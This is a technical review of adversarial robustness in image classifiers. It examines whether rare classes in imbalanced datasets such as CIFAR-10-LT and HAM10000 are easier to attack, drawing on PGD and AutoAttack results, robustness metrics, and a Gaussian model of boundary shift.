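# Data scarcity and the vulnerability of rare classes to adversarial perturbation

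## What an adversarial perturbation is and what makes a class rare

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give the wrong answer. A classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might classify a photograph as "cat" or "truck", or a picture of a skin lesion as "mole" or "melanoma". The altered picture usually looks the same as the original to a person.

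Most research on such attacks uses datasets with equal numbers of examples in every class. In datasets from hospitals or from nature, a few common classes usually supply most of the examples, and many rare classes share the rest. When attacked, a network trained on such an imbalanced dataset tends to lose accuracy on the rare classes first. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is a separate vulnerability or just the poor accuracy that rare classes have even without an attack.

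### Scores, boundaries and margins

An image reaches the network as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes on which much of the evidence rests, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so 3,072 numbers per image. From these the network computes one score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Training needs probabilities, which the softmax function supplies. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, write it as

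$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

where $z_i$ is the score of class $i$. The loss on an example of class $y$ is $-\log p_y$, and training adjusts the network to bring the average loss down. That average runs over examples, not over classes, so a class with 100 examples carries a fiftieth of the weight of a class with 5,000.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the network's two highest class scores tie and its prediction switches from one class to another. The margin of a correctly classified input is its distance from that boundary. Researchers also use "margin" to mean a gap between scores. In *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019) draw the margin as a distance but define it in their formulas as the score of the true class minus the highest score among the others. Doubling every score doubles this gap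 but leaves the boundary, and therefore the distance, unchanged. Only the distance matters to an attacker, because it is how far the input has to move to reach the boundary.

### How an attacker finds a perturbation

The attacker's perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an input $z$ as adversarial for an image $x$ of class $c$ if $z$ lies within distance ε of $x$ and the classifier gives its highest score to a class other than $c$. The usual distance for images is the largest change to any single colour value. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to 8 of the 255 steps in its range.

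*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two groups of points that a straight line separates easily. A square around each point shows the region that the budget allows. The line cuts through some of the squares, and any part of a square on the wrong side of the line consists of adversarial examples. An input withstands every attack within the budget if its margin is larger than ε.

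Such small shifts suffice because thousands of them, each too slight to see, add up to a large change in score. Suppose the difference between two class scores is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values. If the attacker moves each value by ε in whichever direction lowers the difference, the difference falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

A deep network has no such simple formula, so the attacker has to search. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at the image or at a random point within the budget and takes a short step in the direction that raises the loss on the true class fastest. If the step leaves the permitted region, PGD moves the point back to the nearest permitted one. It then repeats the process. A more thorough search can lower accuracy further. Mądry and colleagues' best-known CIFAR-10 network, which they had trained to resist attack, classified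 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% against a single gradient step and to 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD. Accuracy measured this way is an upper limit on accuracy against the strongest attack within the budget, because a better search might find perturbations that PGD missed.

Croce and Hein show that PGD misses some adversarial perturbations. A poorly chosen step size weakens the attack. When the network is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of the usual loss also nearly vanishes, and the search stalls even where the decision boundary is close. Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set the step size automatically, and one of these uses a loss that is unaffected by the scale of the network's scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary, and the fourth, Square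 Attack, uses only the network's outputs and no gradients. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models, and for all but two, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported. The correction matters for rare classes in particular, because some remedies for unequal class sizes rescale the scores. *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that the impressive results of such remedies under PGD fell to ordinary levels under AutoAttack.

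The main defence is adversarial training. At each training step, PGD perturbs the current batch of examples, and the network learns from the perturbed versions with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues describe this as a minimum over a maximum, because the attack searches for the perturbation with the highest loss and training searches for the parameters that make this worst loss as low as possible. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images, which was 95.2% for the same type of network after ordinary training. Wu and colleagues trained a network without adversarial training on a version of CIFAR-10 with unequal class sizes, and PGD at 8/255 reduced its accuracy from 77.2% to 0.0%. At zero accuracy, common classes do no better than rare ones, so most comparisons between them use adversarially trained networks or a much smaller budget.

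### Three ways to count the damage

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack within the budget. Wu and colleagues call the difference boundary error. It is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly when unaltered but that lie close enough to the boundary for the attack to cause an error. Conditional attack success is boundary error divided by clean accuracy, or the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors.

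The choice between these measures can reverse a conclusion about which class is more vulnerable. Suppose a test has 100 images from a common class and 100 from a rare one. The network classifies 90 of the common images correctly, and 45 of those remain correct under attack. It classifies 20 of the rare images correctly, and 10 of those remain correct. The rare class has much lower robust accuracy, at 10% against 45%. But it does better on boundary error, because the attack changed 10 of its correct answers to wrong ones, compared with 45 for the common class. The two classes are equal on conditional attack success, because the attack changed half of the correct answers in each.

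### Few in proportion, or few in number

*The HAM10000 dataset* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) is a practical example of class rarity, with seven classes of very unequal size. It contains 10,015 close-ups of pigmented skin lesions from a university clinic in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland. Researchers still attack classifiers trained on these images, as in *LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

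| Class | Images | Ordinary moles per image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moles (melanocytic nevi) | 6,705 | 1 |
| Melanoma | 1,113 | 6 |
| Benign keratosis | 1,099 | 6 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 514 | 13 |
| Actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease | 327 | 21 |
| Vascular lesions | 142 | 47 |
| Dermatofibroma, a benign skin lesion | 115 | 58 |

The last figure in the table is the collection's imbalance ratio, which is the number of examples in the largest class divided by the number in the smallest. A program that answered "mole" to every image in HAM10000 would be right 67% of the time and would never find a melanoma. For this reason, *A comprehensive study of skin lesion segmentation and classification* warns against relying on overall accuracy. Among the measures it lists instead is balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, on which the same program would score 14%. *TAET*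 (2025), a paper on adversarial training with classes of unequal size, observes that plain accuracy is still the dominant measure in work on attacks.

Dermatofibroma is rare in HAM10000 in two senses. There is imbalance, because moles outnumber it 58 to one, and scarcity, because there are only 115 images to learn from. Either can occur without the other. The ISIC 2017 collection, which Tschandl and colleagues list for comparison, holds 11,861 moles and 1,019 melanomas. A classifier for those two classes would face an imbalance of nearly 12 to one but little scarcity, since it would have about a thousand melanomas to learn from. A dataset of only the dermatofibromas and vascular lesions in HAM10000 would be the opposite case, with 115 and 142 images. The classes would be close to balanced, but both would be small. There is no agreed number of examples below which a class counts as scarce,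 and a class whose members all look alike presumably needs fewer than a varied one.

Counting images also overstates what a class has to offer. HAM10000 includes several photographs of some lesions, from different angles or at different magnifications, and a second picture of the same lesion adds less than a picture of a new one. Cui and colleagues offer a formula for this. If a class contains $N$ distinguishable kinds of image, then $n$ examples are worth

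$$E_n = \frac{1-\beta^n}{1-\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $N$ is 1,000 for both classes. The 115 dermatofibromas then count as about 109 and the 6,705 moles as about 999, so the ratio drops from 58 to 9. On these assumptions, most of the imbalance is repetition among the moles, and the scarcity of dermatofibromas hardly changes.

For training, a rare class is one that the collectors seldom photographed, even if it is common among patients. Tschandl and colleagues describe actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease as common, yet the class that combines them has only 327 images, 295 of which came from the Queensland practice. The largest Viennese series, 3,954 images from a programme that monitors the moles of high-risk patients, contains none.

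### Benchmarks made by thinning

Controlled experiments are difficult with medical collections because researchers can't simply obtain thousands more images of a rare condition such as dermatofibroma. Instead, they take a balanced collection and remove examples. Cui and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, and CIFAR-100, which has 500 in each of a hundred. They reduced the class sizes along an exponential curve, keeping all of the first class and making each later class smaller than the one before it by a constant fraction. They left the test images unchanged. The resulting datasets are called CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT, where LT stands for "long-tailed", after the shape of the curve. Papers in this field therefore call common classes "head" classes and rare ones "tail" classes. Cao and colleagues also used a cruder "step" version, in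 which all the common classes share one size and all the rare classes share another.

Studies of adversarial attacks usually use an imbalance ratio of 50 for CIFAR-10-LT and 10 for CIFAR-100-LT. In CIFAR-10-LT, each class then has about 65% as many images as the one before, so the sizes run 5,000, 3,237, 2,096 and so on down to 100, and about 14,000 of the original 50,000 training images remain. In CIFAR-100-LT, class sizes fall from 500 images to 50. CIFAR-100-LT is therefore much less imbalanced, but its rarest class has only half as many images, so comparing results across the two benchmarks mixes the effect of the imbalance ratio with the opposing effect of the number of images.

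Another drawback of thinning, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge, is that it introduces imbalance and scarcity together. Cutting a class from 5,000 images to 100 reduces both its share of the dataset and its absolute size, and either change could explain a drop in accuracy. The usual CIFAR-10-LT also thins classes in the order the dataset lists them, so aeroplanes are always the most common class and trucks always the rarest. An apparent effect of rarity might therefore be due to something about trucks.

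### The claim and four positions on it

The claim is that rare classes are easier to attack than common ones. In a typical experiment, reported in *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, Cho, Lee and Kim (2025) trained a network on CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 50, using standard adversarial training, and attacked it with PGD at 8/255. The network still classified 29.3% of test images correctly across all ten classes, but only 1.0% in the rarest class. The literature is still small. In May 2026, Zhang, Guo and colleagues noted in *Taming the Long Tail* that most studies of adversarial training use balanced datasets.

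On the most sceptical view, rare classes only appear vulnerable to attack because networks already classify them poorly. The network of Cho and colleagues recognised just 12.7% of the rarest class's unaltered images, so an attack had few correct predictions to overturn. Others blame the class ratio, which they say shifts the decision boundary towards the rare class and shrinks its margins. Those who blame scarcity argue that a hundred images are too few to learn a class from, even if every other class also has a hundred. Some classes may also be hard to learn however many images they have. This seems true of birds, cats and deer, which Wu and colleagues found unusually vulnerable to attack in CIFAR-10, where all classes are the same size.

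## Whether rare classes are easier to attack or only less often classified correctly

Wu and colleagues trained networks on the full CIFAR-10 and on the imbalanced CIFAR-10-LT and compared them class by class. On CIFAR-10-LT, both robust and clean accuracy fell from the common classes to the rare ones, and clean accuracy fell more steeply at the rare end after adversarial training than after ordinary training. *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting* (2021) reports that adversarial training also widened the gap in clean accuracy on three other imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the common classes withstood attack better in networks trained on CIFAR-10-LT than in those trained on balanced data, which they attribute to the network's bias towards predicting common classes.

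Rare classes may have lower robust accuracy merely because they have lower clean accuracy. An attack almost never corrects a mistake that the network made on the unaltered image, so robust accuracy is in practice no higher than clean accuracy. *TAET* proposes balanced robustness, which is balanced accuracy measured on attacked images, and applies it to datasets including one of skin lesion images. But like robust accuracy, this measure counts images that the network misclassified before any attack.

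### Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy

Conditional attack success is a fairer test, because it counts only images the model classified correctly before the attack. The share of correct answers that survive the attack is its complement, and equals robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy. Cho and colleagues report both accuracies but not this share. The last column below gives the share, calculated from their figures for standard adversarial training under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. Tiny-ImageNet-LT is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, thinned so that some classes are rare.

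| Benchmark (imbalance ratio) | Classes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT (50) | All 10 | 52.7% | 29.3% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10-LT (50) | Rarest | 12.7% | 1.0% | 8% |
| CIFAR-100-LT (10) | All 100 | 42.7% | 17.3% | 41% |
| CIFAR-100-LT (10) | Rarest 10 | 20.4% | 7.7% | 38% |
| Tiny-ImageNet-LT (10) | All 200 | 34.9% | 14.2% | 41% |
| Tiny-ImageNet-LT (10) | Rarest 20 | 15.8% | 5.4% | 34% |

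On CIFAR-10-LT, rare classes are easier to attack. The attack overturned 92% of the network's correct answers on trucks, the rarest class, compared with 44% across all classes. On CIFAR-100-LT, rare classes are less often classified correctly but hardly easier to attack. Robust accuracy in the rarest ten classes was 2.2 times lower than the average, but clean accuracy was already 2.1 times lower. Tiny-ImageNet-LT lies between the two, though much closer to CIFAR-100-LT.

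Boundary error would have pointed the other way, since it was 11.7 percentage points for trucks and 23.4 for all classes.

The pattern doesn't depend on the size of the network. With a larger one, Cho and colleagues obtained accuracies that imply 11% of correct answers on trucks survived attack, against 52% overall, on CIFAR-10-LT. The corresponding figures on CIFAR-100-LT were 34% and 41%. The pattern also doesn't depend much on when training stops. The figures in the table come from the point in training with the best PGD accuracy over all classes, which may not be the best point for rare ones. By the end of training, the smaller network recognised 20.8% of trucks instead of 12.7%, but only 11% of those correct answers survived.

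A second set of experiments allows a cleaner comparison, because it separates common classes from rare ones instead of comparing rare ones with everything. Zhao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training*, used the same three benchmarks and imbalance ratios. They report accuracy for all classes and for the rarest 80% of them, so the accuracy of the most common fifth follows by subtraction. For standard adversarial training the results are:

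| Benchmark | Most common fifth: clean, under PGD | Share surviving | Other classes: clean, under PGD | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 96.6%, 78.6% | 81% | 46.3%, 13.2% | 29% |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 59.5%, 23.6% | 40% | 38.9%, 13.3% | 34% |
| Tiny-ImageNet-LT | 51.8%, 16.8% | 32% | 30.6%, 7.3% | 24% |

Again the extra vulnerability is large on CIFAR-10-LT and modest elsewhere. Two other network designs in the same paper gave much the same shares.

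Scarcity alone would make CIFAR-100-LT the worse case. The higher imbalance ratio of CIFAR-10-LT may explain why it isn't, but the benchmarks also differ in how many classes they have and which ones. The two most common classes in CIFAR-10-LT are aeroplanes and cars, and cars may be easy to recognise however common they are. Zhao and colleagues caution that some rare classes may be clearly separable while some moderately common classes stay vulnerable, and a group average would hide both.

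### One displacement can cause both losses

A low survival rate may reflect only a class's low accuracy, not a separate vulnerability. Suppose the images of a class are spread in a bell curve around a typical position relative to the decision boundary, with the misclassified ones on the far side. An attack moves every image a fixed distance towards the boundary. If the centre of the curve lies deep inside the class's own region, few images are close enough to cross. If the centre lies on the boundary, the network misclassifies half the images, and many of the others are close enough to cross. The second class has lower clean accuracy and a lower survival rate, although the attack is no stronger and the curve is no wider.

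In symbols, let $m$ be the distance from the boundary to the centre of the curve and $a$ the reach of the attack, both in standard deviations. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Phi(m), \qquad \text{robust accuracy} = \Phi(m-a),$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For the two most common classes in the CIFAR-10-LT experiment of Zhao and colleagues, accuracies of 96.6% and 78.6% give $m = 1.82$ and $a = 1.03$. For the eight rarer classes, clean accuracy of 46.3% gives $m = -0.09$. If the attack has the same reach there, their robust accuracy should be $\Phi(-1.12)$, or 13.1%. The measured figure was 13.2%.

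Some of that agreement must be luck, since the eight classes differ a good deal from one another and the calculation assumes a bell curve that may not hold. The same calculation predicts 10.7% for the rarer classes of CIFAR-100-LT, where the measured figure was 13.3%, and 6.5% for those of Tiny-ImageNet-LT, where it was 7.3%. The rare classes did no worse on either dataset than expected from their clean accuracy.

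The two sides of the dispute may be describing effects of the same misplaced boundary. Rare images can be easier to attack because they lie closer to the boundary, and the network can misclassify more of them because more lie beyond it. On this account, the loss under attack is real and conditional attack success measures it correctly, but whatever misplaced the boundary is enough to explain it. Cho and colleagues prove a related result for two bell-shaped classes, in which the imbalance ratio shifts the boundary.

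### Attacks on correctly classified images

The shares above are reconstructed from published averages. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, come closer to a direct test because they attacked only correctly classified images and varied the class ratio. They collected photographs for three two-class tasks: bikes and motorbikes, cats and dogs, and men and women. In each task they used 3,500 training images of one class and 3,500, 2,334, 1,500 or 875 of the other, reducing the second class's share of the training set from 50% to about 20%. They kept the test sets balanced.

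Alecci and colleagues then simulated an attacker who has no access to the victim's network and instead trains a substitute, builds perturbations against it, and hopes that they also work on the victim. They describe the effect of class ratio for the task of telling men from women, using the attack that transferred best between networks. When men made up 20% of the victim's training images, attacks on pictures of men succeeded whatever ratio the attacker had used for the substitute. These attacks became harder as the victim's training set approached balance. Attacks on pictures of women were extremely difficult when women were the 80% majority. Majority images also tended to need larger perturbations, which suggests that they lie farther from the decision boundary, although the experiment didn't measure that distance.

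This is good evidence against the simple sceptical view. The comparison follows one class as its share changes, so a general difficulty in recognising men can't explain the trend. The networks also stayed fairly accurate, with F1 scores (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) between 0.82 and 0.92 on this task at the most skewed ratio, compared with 0.86 to 0.95 when the classes were balanced. The minority class still had 875 training images, so it was hardly scarce by the standards of CIFAR-10-LT.

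The experiment differs considerably from the others in this field, though. Its networks had no adversarial training, and the researchers tried attack strengths up to 0.3 of the pixel range, nearly ten times the usual 8/255. They always made the same class the minority in each task, so women were never the rare class. It is also unclear whether they selected images that the substitute classified correctly or images that the victim did. If they used the substitute, some of the apparent successes on minority images were errors that the victim would have made without the attack.

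### False gains under PGD

Any perturbation that PGD misses inflates both the survival rate and robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues found false gains in remedies for unequal class sizes, which show how large this error can be. One such remedy divides a trained network's final weights for each class by $n^{0.3}$, where $n$ is the number of training images in the class. This shrinks the scores of common classes more than those of rare ones.

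| Network on CIFAR-10-LT | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 62.33% | 29.30% | 28.15% |
| Rescaled scores | 73.84% | 39.05% | 28.23% |

Rescaling seems to add almost ten points of robust accuracy under PGD, but it adds less than a tenth of a point under AutoAttack. The share of correct answers that survive the attack rises from 47% to 53% under PGD but falls from 45% to 38% under AutoAttack. A researcher who relied on PGD would therefore wrongly conclude that rescaling had made correct answers harder to overturn.

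The reason lies in the gradient that PGD follows. At the network's last layer it is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,(W_i - W_y),$$

where $y$ is the true class, $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to class $i$, and $W_i$ is the list of final weights for that class. Each wrong class pulls the image towards itself, and the more probable ones pull harder. This normally serves the attacker well, because the most probable wrong class tends to be the easiest to reach.

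Scaling up all the scores gives every wrong class a probability near 0, so the sum vanishes and the search stalls, as Croce and Hein described. Scaling them down makes all the probabilities nearly equal. The sum then points from the true class towards the average of all classes, whatever the image looks like. It also stays the same at every step, so twenty steps accomplish little more than one. Dividing by $n^{0.3}$ reduces the scores of the largest class in CIFAR-10-LT about thirteenfold and those of the smallest about fourfold, so this second failure probably explains the 39.05%.

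Wu and colleagues checked the explanation by multiplying all scores by a common factor, which leaves every prediction unchanged. Clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack stayed the same. Accuracy under PGD was lowest near the original scale and rose when they made the scores larger or smaller.

PGD can also miss a perturbation that would succeed when nothing has been rescaled. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020), whose title refers to terms in a loss, not class sizes, examines attacks that try to increase the highest wrong score minus the true one. When one of the two terms has a much larger gradient, it determines the attack's direction and can lead it away from a successful perturbation. Against four defended networks on ordinary CIFAR-10, attacking the highest wrong score alone succeeded more often than attacking the full difference.

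Standard adversarial training doesn't rescale scores by class, so rescaling is unlikely to explain the low survival of rare classes in networks trained this way. Zhao and colleagues report that one such network, trained on CIFAR-10-LT, had 15.5% accuracy under AutoAttack in the eight rarer classes and, by subtraction, 82.6% in the two most common. The survival rate in the common classes was therefore at least 82.6%. The rare classes could have matched that only if their clean accuracy had been below 19%, but it was 49% in a similar network in the same paper.

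### Small test sets

Measuring conditional attack success also takes more test images than measuring robust accuracy, because it excludes every image that the network misclassified. Suppose a hospital's test set yields 44 correctly classified images of a rare condition, and 30 of them survive an attack. The survival rate is 68%, but the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from roughly 53% to 80%, so the true rate could be the same as that of a common class with a 78% survival rate. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points can take nearly 400 correctly classified images. If the network recognises only 12.7% of a class, getting that many requires about 3,000 test images of the class, while the whole HAM10000 dataset contains only 115 images of dermatofibroma.

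The benchmark results are less uncertain, but some of the gaps could still be due to chance. Cho and colleagues' network correctly classified 127 of the 1,000 truck images in the CIFAR-10 test set, and 10 of those survived the attack, which gives an interval of about 4% to 14%. That is far below the 56% for all classes, so chance in the choice of test images can't explain the gap. On CIFAR-100-LT, 77 of 204 correctly classified images from the rarest classes survived. The interval of 31% to 45% includes the overall figure of 41%, and the interval for Tiny-ImageNet-LT also includes its overall figure. These results alone don't show that the rare classes of either benchmark are easier to attack. Zhao and colleagues compared much larger groups, and their gaps on the same two benchmarks are well outside sampling error.

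Repeated training doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from a small test set. Cho and colleagues trained their own method five times on CIFAR-100-LT, and robust accuracy in the rarest ten classes varied with a standard deviation of only 0.11 points. But every run used the same 1,000 test images, and a fresh sample of that size would on its own shift the result by about 1.2 points.

### Margins without an attack

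An alternative is to estimate margins without running an attack, which avoids the problem of a search that fails. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, do this class by class, building on an earlier measure that gave one figure for a whole network. Each image receives the score

$$g(x) = \sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\{p_y - \max_{j \neq y} p_j,\; 0\},$$

which is the gap between the probability of the true class and that of its strongest rival, times a constant. Shah and colleagues treat this as a certified lower bound on the margin, meaning that no smaller change can alter the prediction. They measure the size of a change by its overall (Euclidean) length, where the experiments above limit the change to each pixel value. The score of a class is the average over its images.

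When the method was applied to 17 published CIFAR-10 networks, all trained to resist attack, cats had the lowest score in 13 and dogs in the other four. In one network, the average score was 0.65 for cars and 0.22 for cats. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so scores can differ about threefold between classes even when none is rare. Networks with higher overall scores tended to have wider gaps between their best and worst classes.

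The GF-Score does not settle whether rare classes are easier to attack, because a misclassified image scores zero. A class can therefore score badly either because the network rarely recognises it or because its margins are small. Two of the five ImageNet networks that Shah and colleagues tested had a class that scored 0.000, which either reason could explain. Dividing a class's score by its clean accuracy would give the average for correctly classified images only, but Shah and colleagues don't do this.

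The certificate assumes that generated images resemble real ones closely enough, and it can be far below the true margin when a network's probabilities are poorly calibrated. It also depends on a temperature, a number that rescales the network's scores before they are converted to probabilities. Changing the temperature from 1 to 2.7 lowered one network's overall score from 0.465 to 0.330 and raised another's from 0.111 to 0.207, without moving either network's decision boundary.

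Small classes are a problem for this method too. With 1,000 images per class, Shah and colleagues can guarantee each of the ten class scores to within 0.069, with 95% confidence. For a class with 44 images, the same formula gives a margin of 0.33, about as large as the highest score for cats in any of the 17 networks. They tested the method only on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and not on any network trained with deliberately unequal classes.

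## How a skewed class ratio moves the boundary towards the rare class

The simplest explanation for a misplaced boundary is the class ratio. A classifier that makes as few errors as possible should assign doubtful cases to the common class, because most of them belong to it. This moves the boundary towards the rare class, even with unlimited examples of both classes.

### Two bell-shaped classes

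Cho and colleagues make this argument exact with a model of two classes. Each input consists of $n$ features, which are numbers such as pixel values. In the common class ($y=+1$), every feature follows a bell curve with its centre at $\eta$. In the rare class ($y=-1$), the centre is at $-\eta$. The standard deviation is always 1, the features vary independently, and $r$ is the imbalance ratio:

$$P(y=+1) = \frac{r}{r+1}, \qquad P(y=-1) = \frac{1}{r+1}, \qquad x_1,\dots,x_n \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

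The classifier computes a weighted sum of the features, adds a constant $b$, and predicts "common" if the result is positive. All features are equally informative, so the best weights are equal. With weights of $1/\sqrt{n}$, the weighted sum $s$ again follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at $d = \sqrt{n}\,\eta$ for the common class and at $-d$ for the rare one. Classification now depends only on $s$, with the boundary at $s = -b$, so a positive $b$ puts the boundary on the rare class's side of the midpoint.

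With $\Phi$ again standing for the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, the classifier gets $\Phi(-d-b)$ of the common class wrong and $\Phi(-d+b)$ of the rare class. Its overall error is

$$\frac{r}{r+1}\,\Phi(-d-b) + \frac{1}{r+1}\,\Phi(-d+b).$$

Suppose the boundary moves a small step towards the rare class. Some common examples change from wrong to right, and some rare ones change from right to wrong. The step is worthwhile as long as it gains more examples than it loses, so at the best position the two numbers are equal. The height of a bell curve at distance $t$ from its centre is proportional to $e^{-t^2/2}$, which gives

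$$r\,e^{-(d+b)^2/2} = e^{-(d-b)^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms of both sides leaves $\ln r = 2db$, and therefore

$$b = \frac{\ln r}{2d} = \frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt{n}\,\eta}.$$

When the classes are equally common, $\ln r$ is zero and the boundary lies at the midpoint. Any larger ratio moves the boundary towards the rare class. Because the shift depends on the logarithm, raising the ratio from 10 to 100 moves the boundary as far as raising it from 1 to 10. The shift is smaller when the classes are far apart, because fewer points could plausibly belong to either class.

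### The boundary that minimises errors under attack

An attacker with budget ε does the most damage by moving every feature by ε towards the other class, which moves $s$ by $\sqrt{n}\,\epsilon$. Minimising errors under attack is therefore the same problem as before, but with the two centres closer together, at $\pm\sqrt{n}(\eta-\epsilon)$. The best constant becomes

$$b = \frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt{n}\,(\eta-\epsilon)}.$$

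The budget has to be smaller than $\eta$, because otherwise the attacker could make the classes indistinguishable.

Theorem 1 of Cho and colleagues gives the resulting errors for the rare class. In the table, the "ordinary" classifier makes the fewest errors on unaltered inputs. The "attack-resistant" classifier makes the fewest errors under attack, so it represents the ideal result of adversarial training.

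| Classifier | Rare-class error, unaltered | Rare-class error, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $\Phi\left(-\sqrt{n}\eta + \frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt{n}\eta}\right)$ | $\Phi\left(-\sqrt{n}(\eta-\epsilon) + \frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt{n}\eta}\right)$ |
| Attack-resistant | $\Phi\left(-\sqrt{n}\eta + \frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt{n}(\eta-\epsilon)}\right)$ | $\Phi\left(-\sqrt{n}(\eta-\epsilon) + \frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt{n}(\eta-\epsilon)}\right)$ |

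The common class has the same formulas with a minus sign before the logarithmic term.

Deep networks can draw much more complicated boundaries than the linear classifiers Cho and colleagues consider, but the extra freedom would not help in this setting. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) proved that for two bell-shaped classes under attacks of limited Euclidean length, no classifier makes fewer errors under attack than the best linear one. When the two classes are equally common, the classifier that makes the fewest errors without an attack is also the best under attack, but when one class is rarer, no classifier can be best at both.

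Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, give the matching result for attacks that limit the change to each feature, as in the model above. Their formulas also show why making a classifier resistant to attack enlarges the shift. The resistant classifier has the same constant as the ordinary one but smaller weights, so its score falls more slowly towards the rare class and reaches zero farther in that direction. If ε is half of $\eta$, the boundary moves twice as far as it does for the ordinary classifier.

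### A worked example

Take $n=4$, $\eta=1$ and $\epsilon=0.5$. The class centres are then at 2 and −2, and the attack moves an input by 1.

| Ratio | Classifier | Shift $b$ | Rare-class error: unaltered, attacked | Common-class error: unaltered, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | 0 | 2.3%, 15.9% | 2.3%, 15.9% |
| 10 | Ordinary | 0.58 | 7.7%, 33.6% | 0.5%, 5.8% |
| 10 | Attack-resistant | 1.15 | 19.8%, 56.0% | 0.1%, 1.6% |
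| 100 | Ordinary | 1.15 | 19.8%, 56.0% | 0.1%, 1.6% |
| 100 | Attack-resistant | 2.30 | 61.9%, 90.4% | below 0.01%, 0.05% |

Conditional attack success against the ordinary classifier rises for the rare class from 14% when the classes are equal in size to 28% at a ratio of 10 and 45% at a ratio of 100. For the common class, it falls from 14% to 5% and then 1.5%. The position of the boundary accounts for the whole difference. At a ratio of 100, the centre of the rare class is only 0.85 from the boundary, which is within the attack's range of 1.

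A shifted boundary makes the rare class easier to attack and the common class harder to attack. Scarcity might explain the first effect, but it is hard to see how a shortage of rare examples alone would cause the second. Wu and colleagues found that common classes withstand attack better after training on CIFAR-10-LT than after training on balanced data, which is good evidence that the class ratio matters in real networks too.

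Corollary 1 of Cho and colleagues states that whenever the classes are unequal in size, the attack-resistant classifier makes more errors on the rare class under attack than the ordinary one does. At a ratio of 100 to 1, the error on the rare class rises from 56% to 90%. The attack-resistant classifier still cuts the overall error under attack, as intended, from 2.1% to 0.94%. But always answering "common" would give an error of 0.99%, so the classifier does only slightly better than one that ignores the rare class.

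Even without an attack, the attack-resistant classifier gets most of the rare class wrong when the class ratio is above about 55. The ordinary classifier does so only at ratios near 3,000.

Overall accuracy on unaltered inputs can hide the damage to the rare class. For the ordinary classifier, the overall error on these inputs falls from 2.3% to 1.2% and then 0.3% as the ratio rises, because guessing "common" is right more often. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues found that, in a model like this one, moderate imbalance instead raises this error for an attack-resistant classifier if the budget is more than half of $\eta$. With a budget of 0.75 in the worked example, the error rises from 2.3% for equal classes to 5.6% at a ratio of 10.

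Cho and colleagues tested their result on simulated data with two features and class ratios of 1, 2 and 5. The rare class lost accuracy as the ratio grew, and it had more errors under attack after adversarial training than after ordinary training. This is unsurprising, because the data were drawn from the model that the result assumes. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10-LT and attacked them with PGD at 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget. Adversarial training gave higher accuracy than ordinary training over all classes, but lower accuracy on the rare ones. This is better support for the result, because photographs may not fit the assumed model of two bell curves.

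### Giving both classes equal weight

If the ratio causes the shift, reweighting the errors should undo it. *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting* analyses the same kind of model but counts each error on the rare class $\rho$ times, which changes the term $\ln r$ to $\ln(r/\rho)$. When $\rho = r$, this term is zero, so the boundary returns to the midpoint and both classes have an error of 16% under attack, as they would if equally common.

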